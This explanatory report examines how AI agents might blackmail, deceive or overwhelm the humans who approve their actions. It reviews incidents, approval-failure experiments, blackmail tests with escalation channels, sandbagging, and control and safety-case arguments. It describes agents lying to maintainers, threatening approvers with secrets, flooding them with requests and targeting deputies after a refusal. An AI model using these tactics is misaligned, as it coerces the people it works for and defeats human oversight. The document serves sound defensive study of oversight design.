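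A British criminal case provides firmer evidence, though the chatbot involved encouraged the user and did not instruct him. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had come up with the plan himself and told a companion chatbot on the app Replika about it, and the chatbot had responded approvingly. Their messages were part of the evidence in the case, and a London court sentenced him to nine years in custody in 2023.

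These systems may have had no plan for the people they influenced. A chatbot playing a romantic partner produces replies that suit the conversation, and an invitation to visit is a natural next step in a romance. The Meta chatbot had nothing to gain from Wongbandue's arrival at the address and no way of knowing whether he had set out. The missions alleged in the Gavalas case may also have had no plan behind them. They resemble the plot of a thriller that a user and a chatbot were writing together, but the user believed it was real.

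If there was no plan, these people weren't human intermediaries. Their cases still bear on what an AI with a plan could do, because they suggest that some people will travel, or even take up a weapon, when a chatbot tells them to or approves. But most of these people were ill or confused, and millions of others use chatbots without doing anything similar. The cases are therefore weak evidence about whether an AI could get one particular administrator to change a setting.

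### How strong is the evidence?

The following table ranks the cases by how well the evidence establishes what the AI system did and that no person directed it.

| Case | Basis of the evidence | Did it threaten anyone? | Did the person do what it wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and myNetwork | Full transcript, two investigations, archived messages | No | No |
| Replika and Windsor Castle | Messages examined in a criminal court | No | The plan was the man's own |
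| Meta chatbot and Wongbandue | Reuters reporting | No | He set out, but the chatbot had no evident aim |
| MJ Rathbun and matplotlib | Public posts, plus an anonymous operator's account | No, it attacked him after he refused | No |
| Gemini and Gavalas | Allegations in a lawsuit | Not as its main method, even as alleged | Partly, as alleged |
| The blackmailed employee | One investor's second-hand story | Yes, as told | Unknown |

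None of these cases shows an AI successfully coercing someone for its own ends. The only case with a clear threat has the least reliable evidence. In the best-documented case, the agent used lies instead of threats, was working on a task people had given it, and failed.

The lack of confirmed cases is somewhat reassuring, given how many agents companies now use, but successful blackmail would be hard to see. Demir could report what he found because he had done nothing wrong and the whole argument took place in public. Someone who had given in to blackmail would have something to hide and no public record to point to.

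## Does human approval protect against this, or give the AI a target?

Mythos 5 failed to get its malicious code into myNetwork because it needed a maintainer's approval and he refused. Many companies that use AI agents rely on the same safeguard. Engineers and lawmakers call it a *human in the loop*, meaning that a person must approve what an AI system does, or can stop it. The systems administrator has this role for the database agent, and that role is the only reason the agent would threaten or deceive her.

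### What an approver needs

An approver is there to catch actions that the system shouldn't take. She can do that reliably only if:

1. she has information about the action that doesn't come from the AI;
2. she has time to examine it;
3. she is competent to judge what she sees;
4. she has the authority to refuse;
5. refusing doesn't cost her anything.

The maintainer of myNetwork got his independent information from a stranger who happened to check the code.

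Deception undermines the first requirement. If the agent writes both the request and the explanation of what it will do, even a careful administrator can only check whether the two are consistent. She may still approve the change despite having plenty of time, skill and authority.

A threat affects the fifth. The blackmailed administrator already knows what the new rights would allow, so better information wouldn't help her. The agent has made refusing worse for her than approving. Her employer can do the same by accident, for instance by criticising staff whose refusals delay a project.

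Dependence mainly affects the third. If the agent has run the database for two years, the administrator may no longer know the system well enough to tell whether the agent needs wider access. Her authority may also become a formality if only the agent can run the nightly job and refusing its request would stop the company's invoices. This can happen even if the agent didn't plan it.

An agent can also use up her time by sending 300 requests a day, each of them harmless.

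### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem of dependence in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about chemical plants and aircraft. Engineers had automated most of the work and left a human operator to watch the machine and take over when it failed.

Skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has only been monitoring an automated system may have lost some of the skill needed to run it. She also has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which is when the job demands the most skill. Bainbridge noted a concern that the first generation of automated plants relied on skills its operators had learned by running plants manually, which later operators would not have.

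Watching is difficult too. Experiments on vigilance found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention to a display on which little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm can do the watching, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails.

Bainbridge thought it a more serious irony that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person can, and then asks a person to check those decisions. That person can't follow the decisions as they happen, so can only judge whether they look acceptable, which Bainbridge called an "impossible task".

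These machines failed by accident, and Bainbridge wanted designers to make their failures obvious. A misaligned agent would have a reason to make its harmful actions as hard to notice as possible. An approver doesn't have to keep watching a dial, since she has to answer each request, but there is a greater danger that she will start answering out of habit.

### How often people approve without looking

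Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users for approval by default before it ran a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of these requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. About 17 per cent refused when it came early in the session, and about 5 per cent when they had already answered 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which a second AI system reviews each command, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

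Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most requests with the automated check, so it had an interest in the result. None of the testers' own files were at risk, so they may have clicked faster than they would at work. But the stakes were just as low at the start of a session, so low stakes don't easily explain why the testers got worse as it went on.

Many users avoid approval requests altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems that agents had caused with people's files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request contained too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script could do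 anything.

Better information makes a considerable difference. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent asks to send a report to the auditor, which sounds fine, but it has earlier copied the raw invoices into that report. The volunteers saw one of four displays:

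| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier events | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show their combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

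In the last two displays, a separate recorder supplies the facts instead of the agent. The difference between those two could be due to chance, but the fall from 55 to 24 per cent is much too large to dismiss as chance. With the best display, about a quarter of the unsafe requests were still approved.

People are also inclined to approve things they never asked for. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 34 people without a software background approved or refused every action that an assistant proposed during a simulated day. They approved 40 per cent of the actions that went beyond their instructions, or 32 per cent excluding a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. But 12 of the 34 also let the assistant read their private messages. Another group could set rules in advance. They mostly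 chose to have the assistant ask them each time, and then approved two-thirds of its requests to go beyond their instructions.

An approver's confidence is also weak evidence that the work is sound. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers code from an agent, some of it with hidden defects that the automatic checks had missed. The programmers missed 43 of 71 hidden defects, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A visible failure made them more alert, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the results suggest that people will give little scrutiny to an agent that seldom makes obvious mistakes.

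The experiment closest to deliberate deception is Li, Dai and colleagues' *Are You Sure?* (2026), in which 303 people worked with agents that the researchers had tampered with. A recruitment assistant, for instance, ranked candidates according to an instruction hidden in a CV. Among people who saw only a general warning at the start, 8.6 per cent noticed anything unusual. Alerts that interrupted their work raised this to 25 per cent. Technical experts did no better than anyone else.

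All these results fit automation bias, but the tasks were too different to give a single rate at which approvers fail. Little was at stake, so people may be better at this than the results suggest. The risk may also be greater than in these experiments, because none of the agents chose its approver, studied her and adapted its request to her. None of the experiments threatened anyone, so we don't know how many approvers would resist blackmail.

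### Laws that require a human

Governments have made human approval a condition for using algorithms in decisions about bail, welfare and policing. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that most research suggests people can't provide the oversight required. He argued that because the policies are written as if people could, they make it acceptable to use a faulty algorithm, give everyone a false sense of security, and let agencies and suppliers blame the junior employee who was supposed to catch the error.

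Human approval could make matters worse by creating a false sense of security. Suppose an agent without an approver would have enough access to attempt one harmful action a year. Because someone approves its actions, the company gives it enough access to attempt five. If the approver stops three-quarters of them, an average of 1.25 a year still get through, compared with one if the company had used no approver and kept the agent's access limited.

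Green would keep human oversight but require an agency to first justify using an algorithm at all, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then get public approval. In 2025 he added that reviewers have many cases and a tight schedule, as reported in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*. His survey covered algorithms that advise officials, not agents that send email, but the newer experiments mostly support his first point.

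The European Union's AI Act relies on human oversight for *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form a safety component of a medical device. The current text of *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, requires that people be able to oversee these systems effectively while they are in use. The provider must supply the system in a way that lets overseers understand its abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Policing, migration, border control and asylum can be exempt from this two-person check if the law considers it disproportionate.

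None of these duties applies yet. According to an annotated copy of *Article 14*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

Article 14 covers an overseer's understanding and her power to refuse fairly well. It doesn't specify how much time she should have, protect her if her employer dislikes her refusals, or address a system that lies to her or threatens her. It also applies only to high-risk systems, and an agent that maintains an ordinary company's database probably wouldn't count as one.

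Being aware of automation bias may not help much either. Dissanayake and colleagues told their programmers beforehand that the automatic checks covered only basic functions, and the programmers still missed most of the hidden defects. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act focuses on providers' duties and doesn't adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is also hard to establish whether oversight is "effective". A regulator can easily check that a system has a stop button, but would need an experiment to find out whether anyone would press it in time.

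### What a second approver adds

The Act's rule for biometric matches reflects a common intuition that two approvers are safer than one. The second approver adds less protection if both make the same mistakes.

Suppose that an agent can mislead any one approver with probability 0.2, and that it needs both to approve. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that it misleads both is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If their mistakes have a correlation of *ρ*, the chance is

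*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the chance of misleading one of them. With *ρ* = 0.5, this gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12.

| How the approvers judge the request | Chance the agent misleads the second, if it has misled the first | Chance it misleads both |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| With a correlation of 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Wholly from the same AI-written summary | 1 | 0.2 |

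In the last case the second approver adds nothing, and neither would a third or a tenth.

Adding approvers doesn't make up for a lack of independence in the middle case either. A correlation of 0.5 can arise if all the approvers rely on the same summary half the time and check independently the other half. With two approvers, the agent then succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.12, as before. With ten, it still succeeds with probability 0.10, because when they all rely on the same summary, an agent that gets past one of them gets past all ten. With two fully independent approvers, the probability is only 0.04.

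The experiment with the four displays also supports this. Reviewers who saw only a short description approved 55 per cent of unsafe requests. Even if two such reviewers made independent mistakes, both would approve about 30 per cent, which is more than the 24 per cent approved by a single reviewer with the best display. Requiring two reviewers also means refusing more legitimate requests. With the best display, each reviewer approved 86 per cent of these, so two independent reviewers would both approve only about 74 per cent. Colleagues who keep having good requests refused will look for a way around the rule.

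Approval also protects less when the agent needs only one of several approvers than when it needs them all. If five administrators can each extend its rights, the agent can try all five. Even with two, each with a 20% chance of being misled, the chance that it misleads at least one is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, if their mistakes are independent. A company that adds a second administrator to answer requests faster therefore makes the agent more likely to succeed.

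Threatening many approvers is harder for the agent than deceiving them. It can send the same false summary to ten approvers as easily as to one, and the summary may mislead them all for the same reason, but to blackmail ten approvers it normally needs ten secrets. If the agent has usable leverage over any given person with probability 0.1, it has leverage over both of two unrelated people with probability 0.01. Exceptions include two approvers who share a secret or who both depend on a service the agent could stop.

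A blackmailed approver also knows that something is wrong, and a second approver gives her someone to tell, whereas if both approvers believe the same lie, neither knows there is a problem to report. But the blackmailed approver may instead assure her colleague that she has checked the request and that it is fine. He is likely to trust her, so a second signature protects much less if he looks only at the first signature and doesn't check the request himself.

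### Would it be safer to remove the approver?

The case for removing the approver is that she is a target only because she has the power to approve. If the agent could extend its own rights, it would have no use for her emails. The more an organisation relies on one person's signature, the more an AI gains by finding out what she fears. An employer who puts someone in that position without protecting her exposes her to blackmail, and to blame if she gives in.

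But removing the approver protects her from blackmail only by giving the agent the access it would have blackmailed her to get. Without an approver or some other check, every harmful action goes ahead. Even the reviewers with the least information stopped 45 per cent of unsafe requests, and Anthropic's testers, who did worst, stopped about one in seven dangerous commands. Needing approval also forces the agent to contact someone who may expose it. Having no approver is safer only if the company responds by giving the agent less power, as in the calculation about false security.

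A company can also replace the approver with a second AI, which doesn't get tired after 50 requests and has no marriage that a blackmailer could threaten. Anthropic says its automated check has already stopped one of its own agents in a case much like the database agent's. Someone had asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing records, but it chose a role with full administrative control of the account.

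However, an AI approver can still be deceived. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), one AI agent tried to get another to approve something. The second agent approved in 40 to 44 per cent of the conversations that contained a false claim, and in 27 per cent of those that didn't. This is only a correlation, but it gives no reason to think that AI approvers detect lies. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems.

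Refusing an action doesn't always prevent the outcome either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), about how software practitioners decide on permissions, raises the question of what "deny" means when the agent can find another way. Finding another way is often useful, since an agent that can't read a confidential file may finish its task without it. But if the administrator refuses to extend the agent's rights and the agent then asks her deputy, her refusal has only changed which person the agent targets.

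People may be better at judging a few large decisions than many small ones. Claude Code's users rejected 39 per cent of its plans, compared with 3 per cent of its requests to run individual commands. They were evidently reading the plans, though they may have rejected them because they wanted a different plan rather than because they were looking for danger. People also do more to oversee agents than approve single actions. The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results.

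The evidence favours keeping human approval for the few actions that would be hard to undo, and not counting it as a safeguard for the hundreds of routine ones. An employer could reasonably ask the administrator to judge one change of access rights a month, if her screen showed what the change would do and she could refuse without having to justify it to an impatient manager. She can't judge 300 a day from the agent's own descriptions.

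## What would protect people and organisations?

An agent can blackmail an administrator even if she reviews only one request a month, with a clear screen and plenty of time. For the blackmail to work, the agent needs something to threaten her with, she has to believe that refusing is worse than complying, and her approval alone has to be enough. Deceiving her works only if she doesn't discover what the request is for. A defence can remove any one of these conditions. Most of the evidence on how to do this comes from banks, aviation and intelligence agencies, which have dealt with human fraud, error and betrayal for much longer than AI agents have existed.

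### Giving the agent less to threaten with

If staff sent maintenance requests to a separate address, the database agent could work from that mailbox alone and would never come across the administrator's secrets. The company could also let the agent send messages only to the maintenance queue. The agent then couldn't carry out a threat to write to the administrator's manager, and if she knew about the restriction, she would know the threat was empty.

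Security specialists call this *least privilege*, meaning that each user gets only the access the job requires. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) lists insiders who misused their legitimate access, including Chelsea Manning, an American Army intelligence analyst who leaked classified reports and diplomatic cables. Manning could reach about 250,000 cables partly because American agencies had begun sharing files widely after the attacks of September 2001, when critics blamed them for keeping warnings from one another. After the leak, the State Department cut its cable database off from the military network. This protected the cables from future leakers, but analysts who needed them for legitimate work lost access too.

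Companies face the same trade-off, because an assistant that answers an executive's email has to read it, including any secrets. As a partial remedy, Dassanayake and colleagues suggest removing personal details from the system's memory so that it can't build up a profile of each employee. But many people like an assistant that remembers them, and limiting its memory doesn't help if the secret is in the email it is answering.

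Restricting whom an agent can contact is easiest when its work doesn't involve outsiders. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company disconnected the systems on which it trains its most advanced models from the internet after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape from those systems, to find weaknesses first. A model in training doesn't need to contact outsiders, but an agent that books conference venues does, so it can't be isolated in the same way.

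### Making it safe to refuse

People will still have secrets, and an agent may learn one during ordinary work. The leverage this gives the agent depends on what would happen to the person if the secret came out. Under American guidelines for security clearances, concealed misconduct counts as a risk because somebody could exploit it, and steps to remove the vulnerability count in the person's favour. An employee who has already told her employer about an affair can't be threatened with exposure to her employer, although the agent could still threaten to tell her husband.

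Herbig's study of American spies, discussed earlier, fits this reasoning, since blackmail over homosexuality became much less effective once exposure stopped ending careers. An ordinary company could apply the same idea by naming someone outside the administrator's line of management who will take her report of a threat without needing the full secret. That person would need the power to cut off the agent's access within minutes, before it can react. If the secret comes out anyway, the administrator may also need practical help, such as legal advice or time off.

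Aviation suggests that people will report their own mistakes when it is safe. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers and others, which has received more than two million reports. NASA removes names from the reports, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise people for unintentional violations they report within ten days. But this protection excludes deliberate violations and crimes. An administrator who changed a setting because an AI threatened her did so deliberately, so a company that wanted her to report it would have to offer more protection than the regulator offers pilots.

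Companies also often learn about fraud from people rather than from controls. *Occupational Fraud 2024*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners of cases its members had investigated, reported that tips uncovered 43 per cent of the frauds, over three times as many as any other method. About half of the tips came from employees. These figures exclude frauds that nobody discovered, and a colleague who notices something odd has less to lose by speaking up than someone being blackmailed. Still, they suggest that a reporting channel should be open to witnesses as well as victims.

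An employer that promises not to punish people who come forward gives up some of its power to deter misconduct. If the emails show that the administrator claimed overtime she never worked, the company may be unwilling to overlook it. It could still promise that reporting a threat will count heavily in an employee's favour, and that nobody will lose their job over private matters. Some employees might invent a threat to excuse their wrongdoing, but the company can usually check this against the agent's message logs.

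### What the criminal law excuses

Someone who commits a crime because of a threat may have the defence of *duress*, but the defence is narrow. In England, the defendant must reasonably have believed that she or someone close to her faced death or serious injury, and a person of reasonable firmness might also have given in. She must also have had no reasonable way to avoid the threat, such as going to the police. Duress is never a defence to murder or attempted murder. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, similarly requires a threat of unlawful force against a person.

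A threat to reveal a secret therefore can't support a defence of duress. In *Valderrama-Vega*, an English appeal from 1985, a man who had smuggled cocaine said that criminals had threatened to kill or injure him and to reveal his homosexuality, and that he had money troubles. The court held that only the threats of violence could support the defence, though they didn't have to be his only reason for smuggling. If the database agent threatens to send the administrator's emails to her manager, and the access she grants helps it to commit a crime, she may be guilty as well. A prosecutor might drop the case because of the threat, or a judge might reduce her sentence, but she can't rely on either.

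Complying also makes her position worse. She began with an embarrassing secret, but now she may have committed an offence, and the agent has the evidence. Reporting the blackmail would then mean confessing to a crime, so a law meant to discourage people from giving in also encourages those who have given in to keep quiet. Even people who were only deceived have reason to worry. They usually lack the knowledge that a crime requires, but the two women in the Kim Jong-nam case spent two years in custody before the murder charges were dropped.

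Courts keep the defence of duress narrow partly because it is easy to claim and hard to disprove, and because criminals could give accomplices an excuse by threatening them. Britain's Modern Slavery Act 2015 gives some victims a broader defence. A victim of slavery or trafficking who was compelled to commit an offence can use it even if nobody threatened violence, provided that a reasonable person in the same situation would have had no realistic alternative. It excludes a long list of serious crimes. A similar defence for people blackmailed by an AI would also be open to abuse, but the AI's threats would normally leave a written record, which most defendants who plead duress cannot produce.

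A simpler reform would be for prosecutors to publish a policy of leniency towards people who report quickly. Even if a company promises not to dismiss the administrator, the state could still charge her.

### Requiring more than one person

If dangerous actions require more than one person, the agent gains less by coercing or manipulating any one of them. Auditors call this requirement *separation of duties*. The standard example of what happens without it is Barings, a British bank that collapsed in 1995. Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, also ran the office that recorded and settled his trades, so he could hide his losses until they reached £827 million. If other people had run that office, they would have had to question his figures or join in the fraud.

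After Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a systems administrator, leaked classified files in 2013, the National Security Agency announced that it would require two people for some administrator actions. Organisations often adopt such rules after the damage is done, because a second signature takes staff time every day and guards against a disaster that may never happen. The rule is also hard to apply in a small company where only one person understands the system. And as the earlier calculation about approvers showed, a second person who relies on the first one's judgement adds little protection.

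Lies call for a different remedy, which is to confirm the request through another channel. Early in 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. He suspected a scam, but then joined a video call with computer-generated fakes that looked and sounded like the officer and several colleagues, and he transferred about HK$200 million. He discovered the fraud when he later contacted the company's head office. Calling a number he already had before transferring the money would have prevented it.

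The call with the fake colleagues was also a check, but the fraudsters controlled it. Confirmation works only if the person starts it, using contact details that didn't come from the request. The administrator would have to ring her manager on his usual number rather than reply to the email or use its link. This takes a few minutes, and fraudsters usually object that there is no time or that the matter is confidential. A firm rule requiring this check helps, because she can then follow it without seeming to distrust anyone. Confirmation doesn't help against blackmail, since a blackmailed administrator already knows who is asking.

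### Finding out who is asking

Confirmation is harder for a courier or freelance worker, who has no manager to ring and may not know that the client is a machine. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people who deal with them directly are told they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This would have applied to something like the TaskRabbit test, in which the worker asked and the model lied. But the duty binds companies, and a misaligned agent hiding its purpose would have little reason to identify itself.

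Platforms are better placed than agents to tell workers that a task comes from an AI. RentAHuman, for example, could have shown workers which tasks had arrived through software channels, instead of labelling those posters as human. But disclosure doesn't necessarily change what people do. In the experiment by Leib and colleagues, people given dishonest advice lied just as much when they knew it came from an AI. A worker who learns that an AI ordered a delivery still doesn't know what is in the parcel. Disclosure would mainly help investigators, who could see that the same agent had ordered several apparently unrelated errands.

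A platform can connect the errands only if it knows who is behind each account. Banks have to verify their customers for the same reason, but criminals who can't open accounts in their own names pay other people, called *money mules*, to open accounts or move money through existing ones. An AI that faced an identity check could also pay someone to open an account, which is the job the worker was hired for in the TaskRabbit test.

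Identity checks therefore add a person to the plan instead of stopping it. This is still useful, because the mule's name gives investigators a lead and the mule can tell them what they know. The checks also burden honest clients and exclude some people who lack documents or have good reasons not to give their names. A platform could reduce the burden by asking for identification only from clients who use software channels or post many tasks.

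### Giving the model another way to object

These defences assume that the agent will attempt coercion or manipulation, but a company might also make an attempt less likely. The original blackmail tests left the model few alternatives, and Claude Opus 4 mostly preferred to plead its case when it could. This suggests that giving agents a proper way to object could help.

Gomez tested this in *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment* (2025), drawing on two ideas about human offenders. According to the *critical pathway* model, employees who harm their employer usually do so after some stress, such as a demotion, that the employer handled badly. *Situational crime prevention* tries to make offending harder or less tempting by changing the surroundings instead of the offender. Gomez applied both to the scenario with Kyle, using ten models and 66,600 runs. In the main intervention,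 the model could escalate its concerns to an independent channel that guaranteed a pause and an outside review.

| Condition | Average blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| No mitigation | 38.73% |
| Escalation channel | 1.21% |
| Escalation channel plus emails about compliance | 0.85% |

The channel cut blackmail by about 97 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 had used the affair as pressure even when nothing threatened them or their goals, and the channel stopped that too. A company can add the channel itself to a model it has bought, unlike the training that reduced blackmail in later Claude models.

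But this is the same story about Kyle that most models had failed before, and a model could have used the channel because it recognised the story as a test. The notice about compliance might itself have given the test away. The channel also partly serves the model's goal, since the wipe stops while someone reviews it. The averages don't measure what a model would do after the reviewer turned it down. A channel like this should help with a system that blackmails for lack of an alternative, but a system with a goal that no reviewer would accept might use it to gain time.

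The pause also has to include a real review, which costs money. If a company ran 1,000 agents that each raised one objection a week, and each review took 15 minutes, the reviews would take 250 hours a week, or the work of six to seven full-time staff. Tired reviewers would approve objections as carelessly as users approve commands.

Pistillo and colleagues mention government programmes that approach employees who seem to be heading towards a harmful act, and note that most such programmes define an insider as a person, which excludes AI systems. They recommend testing models in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and limiting what they can do if both testing and monitoring fail. These recommendations are sensible, but Pistillo and colleagues give no data on how well the measures work on AI.

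### Arguing that a deployment is safe

A company that has adopted several of these defences still needs to decide whether they are enough. In aviation and nuclear power, operators write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. Dassanayake and colleagues propose that AI companies do the same for manipulation before they let their own staff use a new model. A company could argue that the model can't manipulate staff, that it wouldn't try, or that safeguards would stop it.

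An *inability* argument needs experiments in which the model tries as hard as it can and fails. Developers would first have to undo the training that makes it refuse, because otherwise they would be measuring its reluctance. Dassanayake and colleagues give as an example of a sufficient result 99 per cent confidence that the model succeeds in fewer than 0.1 per cent of attempts at each task. That is a demanding standard when every attempt needs a human participant. Even if the model never succeeded, the company would need *n* independent attempts such that

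0.999^*n* ≤ 0.01,

which gives *n* ≈ 4,600. A single success would raise the number to about 6,600.

Even this would leave a considerable risk. The same paper's example of an acceptable risk is a chance of at most one in a million per year that a model copies its own *weights*, the numbers that make it up, out of the company. If each attempt to manipulate someone into helping succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time, the model could try only once every thousand years and stay within that limit. The rest of the reduction in risk would have to come from safeguards or from evidence that the model seldom tries.

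Companies can also test for the abilities a model would use to manipulate people. Dassanayake and colleagues list situational awareness, long-term planning and theory of mind. They consider this indirect evidence weaker than direct evidence, because a model may find a method that doesn't need all three, or make up for weak planning with a good understanding of people. A model might also deliberately do badly in a test (*sandbagging*). Researchers can look for this by adding random noise to the model's weights. Noise should make a model that isn't sandbagging steadily worse, so a model that improves at first was probably sandbagging.

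In 2025, Dassanayake and colleagues thought that companies could rely on the models of the time being unable to manipulate people. That is much harder to defend now that AI has outperformed professional fundraisers in writing and Mythos 5 has invented two people to win an argument. An AI company can no longer assume that a model couldn't turn its staff against it, though neither result shows that a model could.

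In a *control* argument, the company assumes the model might be able and willing to manipulate people, and relies on safeguards to catch or contain it. These include monitoring conversations between the model and staff, limiting the influence the model's messages can have, and preparing people and systems to withstand an attempt. To test the safeguards, one team trains a stand-in model to attack them, and the company counts how often it gets through. The count is convincing only if the stand-in is at least as skilled as the real model, and the people it targets are at least as easy to influence as the company's most susceptible employee.

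The second condition is especially hard to meet for coercion, because researchers can't ethically blackmail volunteers. Dassanayake and colleagues expect that another AI system would have to play the victim. But an AI has no marriage or career to lose, and nobody has shown that it gives in to the same threats as a frightened person. The evidence for safeguards against threats may therefore be the weakest. Slow changes are also hard to test. A system might spend months persuading a team that safety checks are excessive without sending any single message that a monitor would flag, so Dassanayake and colleagues also suggest anonymous staff surveys and interviews.

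Controlling AI models also takes substantial computing power. OpenAI now monitors every internal use of its frontier models that involves tools. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. OpenAI hasn't published evidence on how well it catches a model that is manipulating a colleague rather than attacking a computer.

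A *trustworthiness* argument is that the model could manipulate people but won't. It is the only one of the three that could work for a system more capable than any team that might test it, but it currently has the least support. One source of evidence is the *honeypot*, a staged situation that gives the model a chance to misbehave, for example by manipulating a fictional employee who has a secret and useful access. The blackmail tests were honeypots, so evaluation awareness weakens this evidence too. Training records that show declining manipulation have a similar problem, because training may have taught the model to hide it. Dassanayake and colleagues conclude that such evidence can support the other arguments but shouldn't yet be relied on alone.

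Outsiders may be able to strengthen a developer's safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research will examine some of OpenAI's models, including unreleased ones, for signs that they covertly work against their developers, and will assess whether existing safeguards would detect this. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says the company is still working towards full safety cases, and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

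### What the rules cover

AI companies publish frameworks that specify which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. Most of these frameworks treat manipulation as something people do with AI.

Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. Under version 3.1 (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, and severe harm can reasonably be expected to result. DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and lists it under misuse, meaning that a person uses the model to cause the harm. It recommends only moderately strict security for such models because it expects the harm to develop slowly and society to be able to defend itself. That may be true of propaganda, but it is less reassuring when one message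 to the right administrator is enough to cause the harm.

A separate threshold deals with models that might undermine human control themselves. It depends on whether a model understands its situation and can get round basic oversight, and it doesn't mention manipulation. When a model reaches the threshold, DeepMind periodically reassesses the risk, including from high-risk internal use. DeepMind could consider manipulation of its staff in those assessments, but the framework doesn't require it to. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, calls the new version an improvement but criticises its reliance on the company's own judgement.

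OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. The first version of its framework tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and autonomy. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped it. To be tracked, a risk now has to meet five criteria:

1. There is a plausible way for the ability to cause severe harm.
2. OpenAI can measure the ability.
3. The harm would be severe, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
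4. The harm wasn't possible with the tools available in 2021.
5. The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI concluded that persuasion doesn't meet these criteria, but didn't specify which ones it fails, and added that many of the problems need solutions across society. It said it would deal with persuasion by limiting political campaigning, investigating misuse, and using its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The decision was controversial. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were split over the new framework as a whole. Some praised its clearer categories and its attention to models that evade safeguards.

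The criteria make some sense for political persuasion, which works slowly and has a long history. They fit less well when an AI manipulates one person as a step towards something worse, because the severe harm then comes later. OpenAI partly recognises this in its framework, which includes successful "social engineering attacks" under long-range autonomy, an ability it studies but doesn't track. If a model is also highly capable in a tracked area such as cybersecurity, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI also has a Model Spec covering the model's own conduct, which it revised in October 2026 to emphasise honesty and people's ability to make their own decisions, but it admitted that its models don't yet fully follow it, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

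OpenAI was preparing a new version of its framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The changes OpenAI announced then concerned isolation, network access and permissions.

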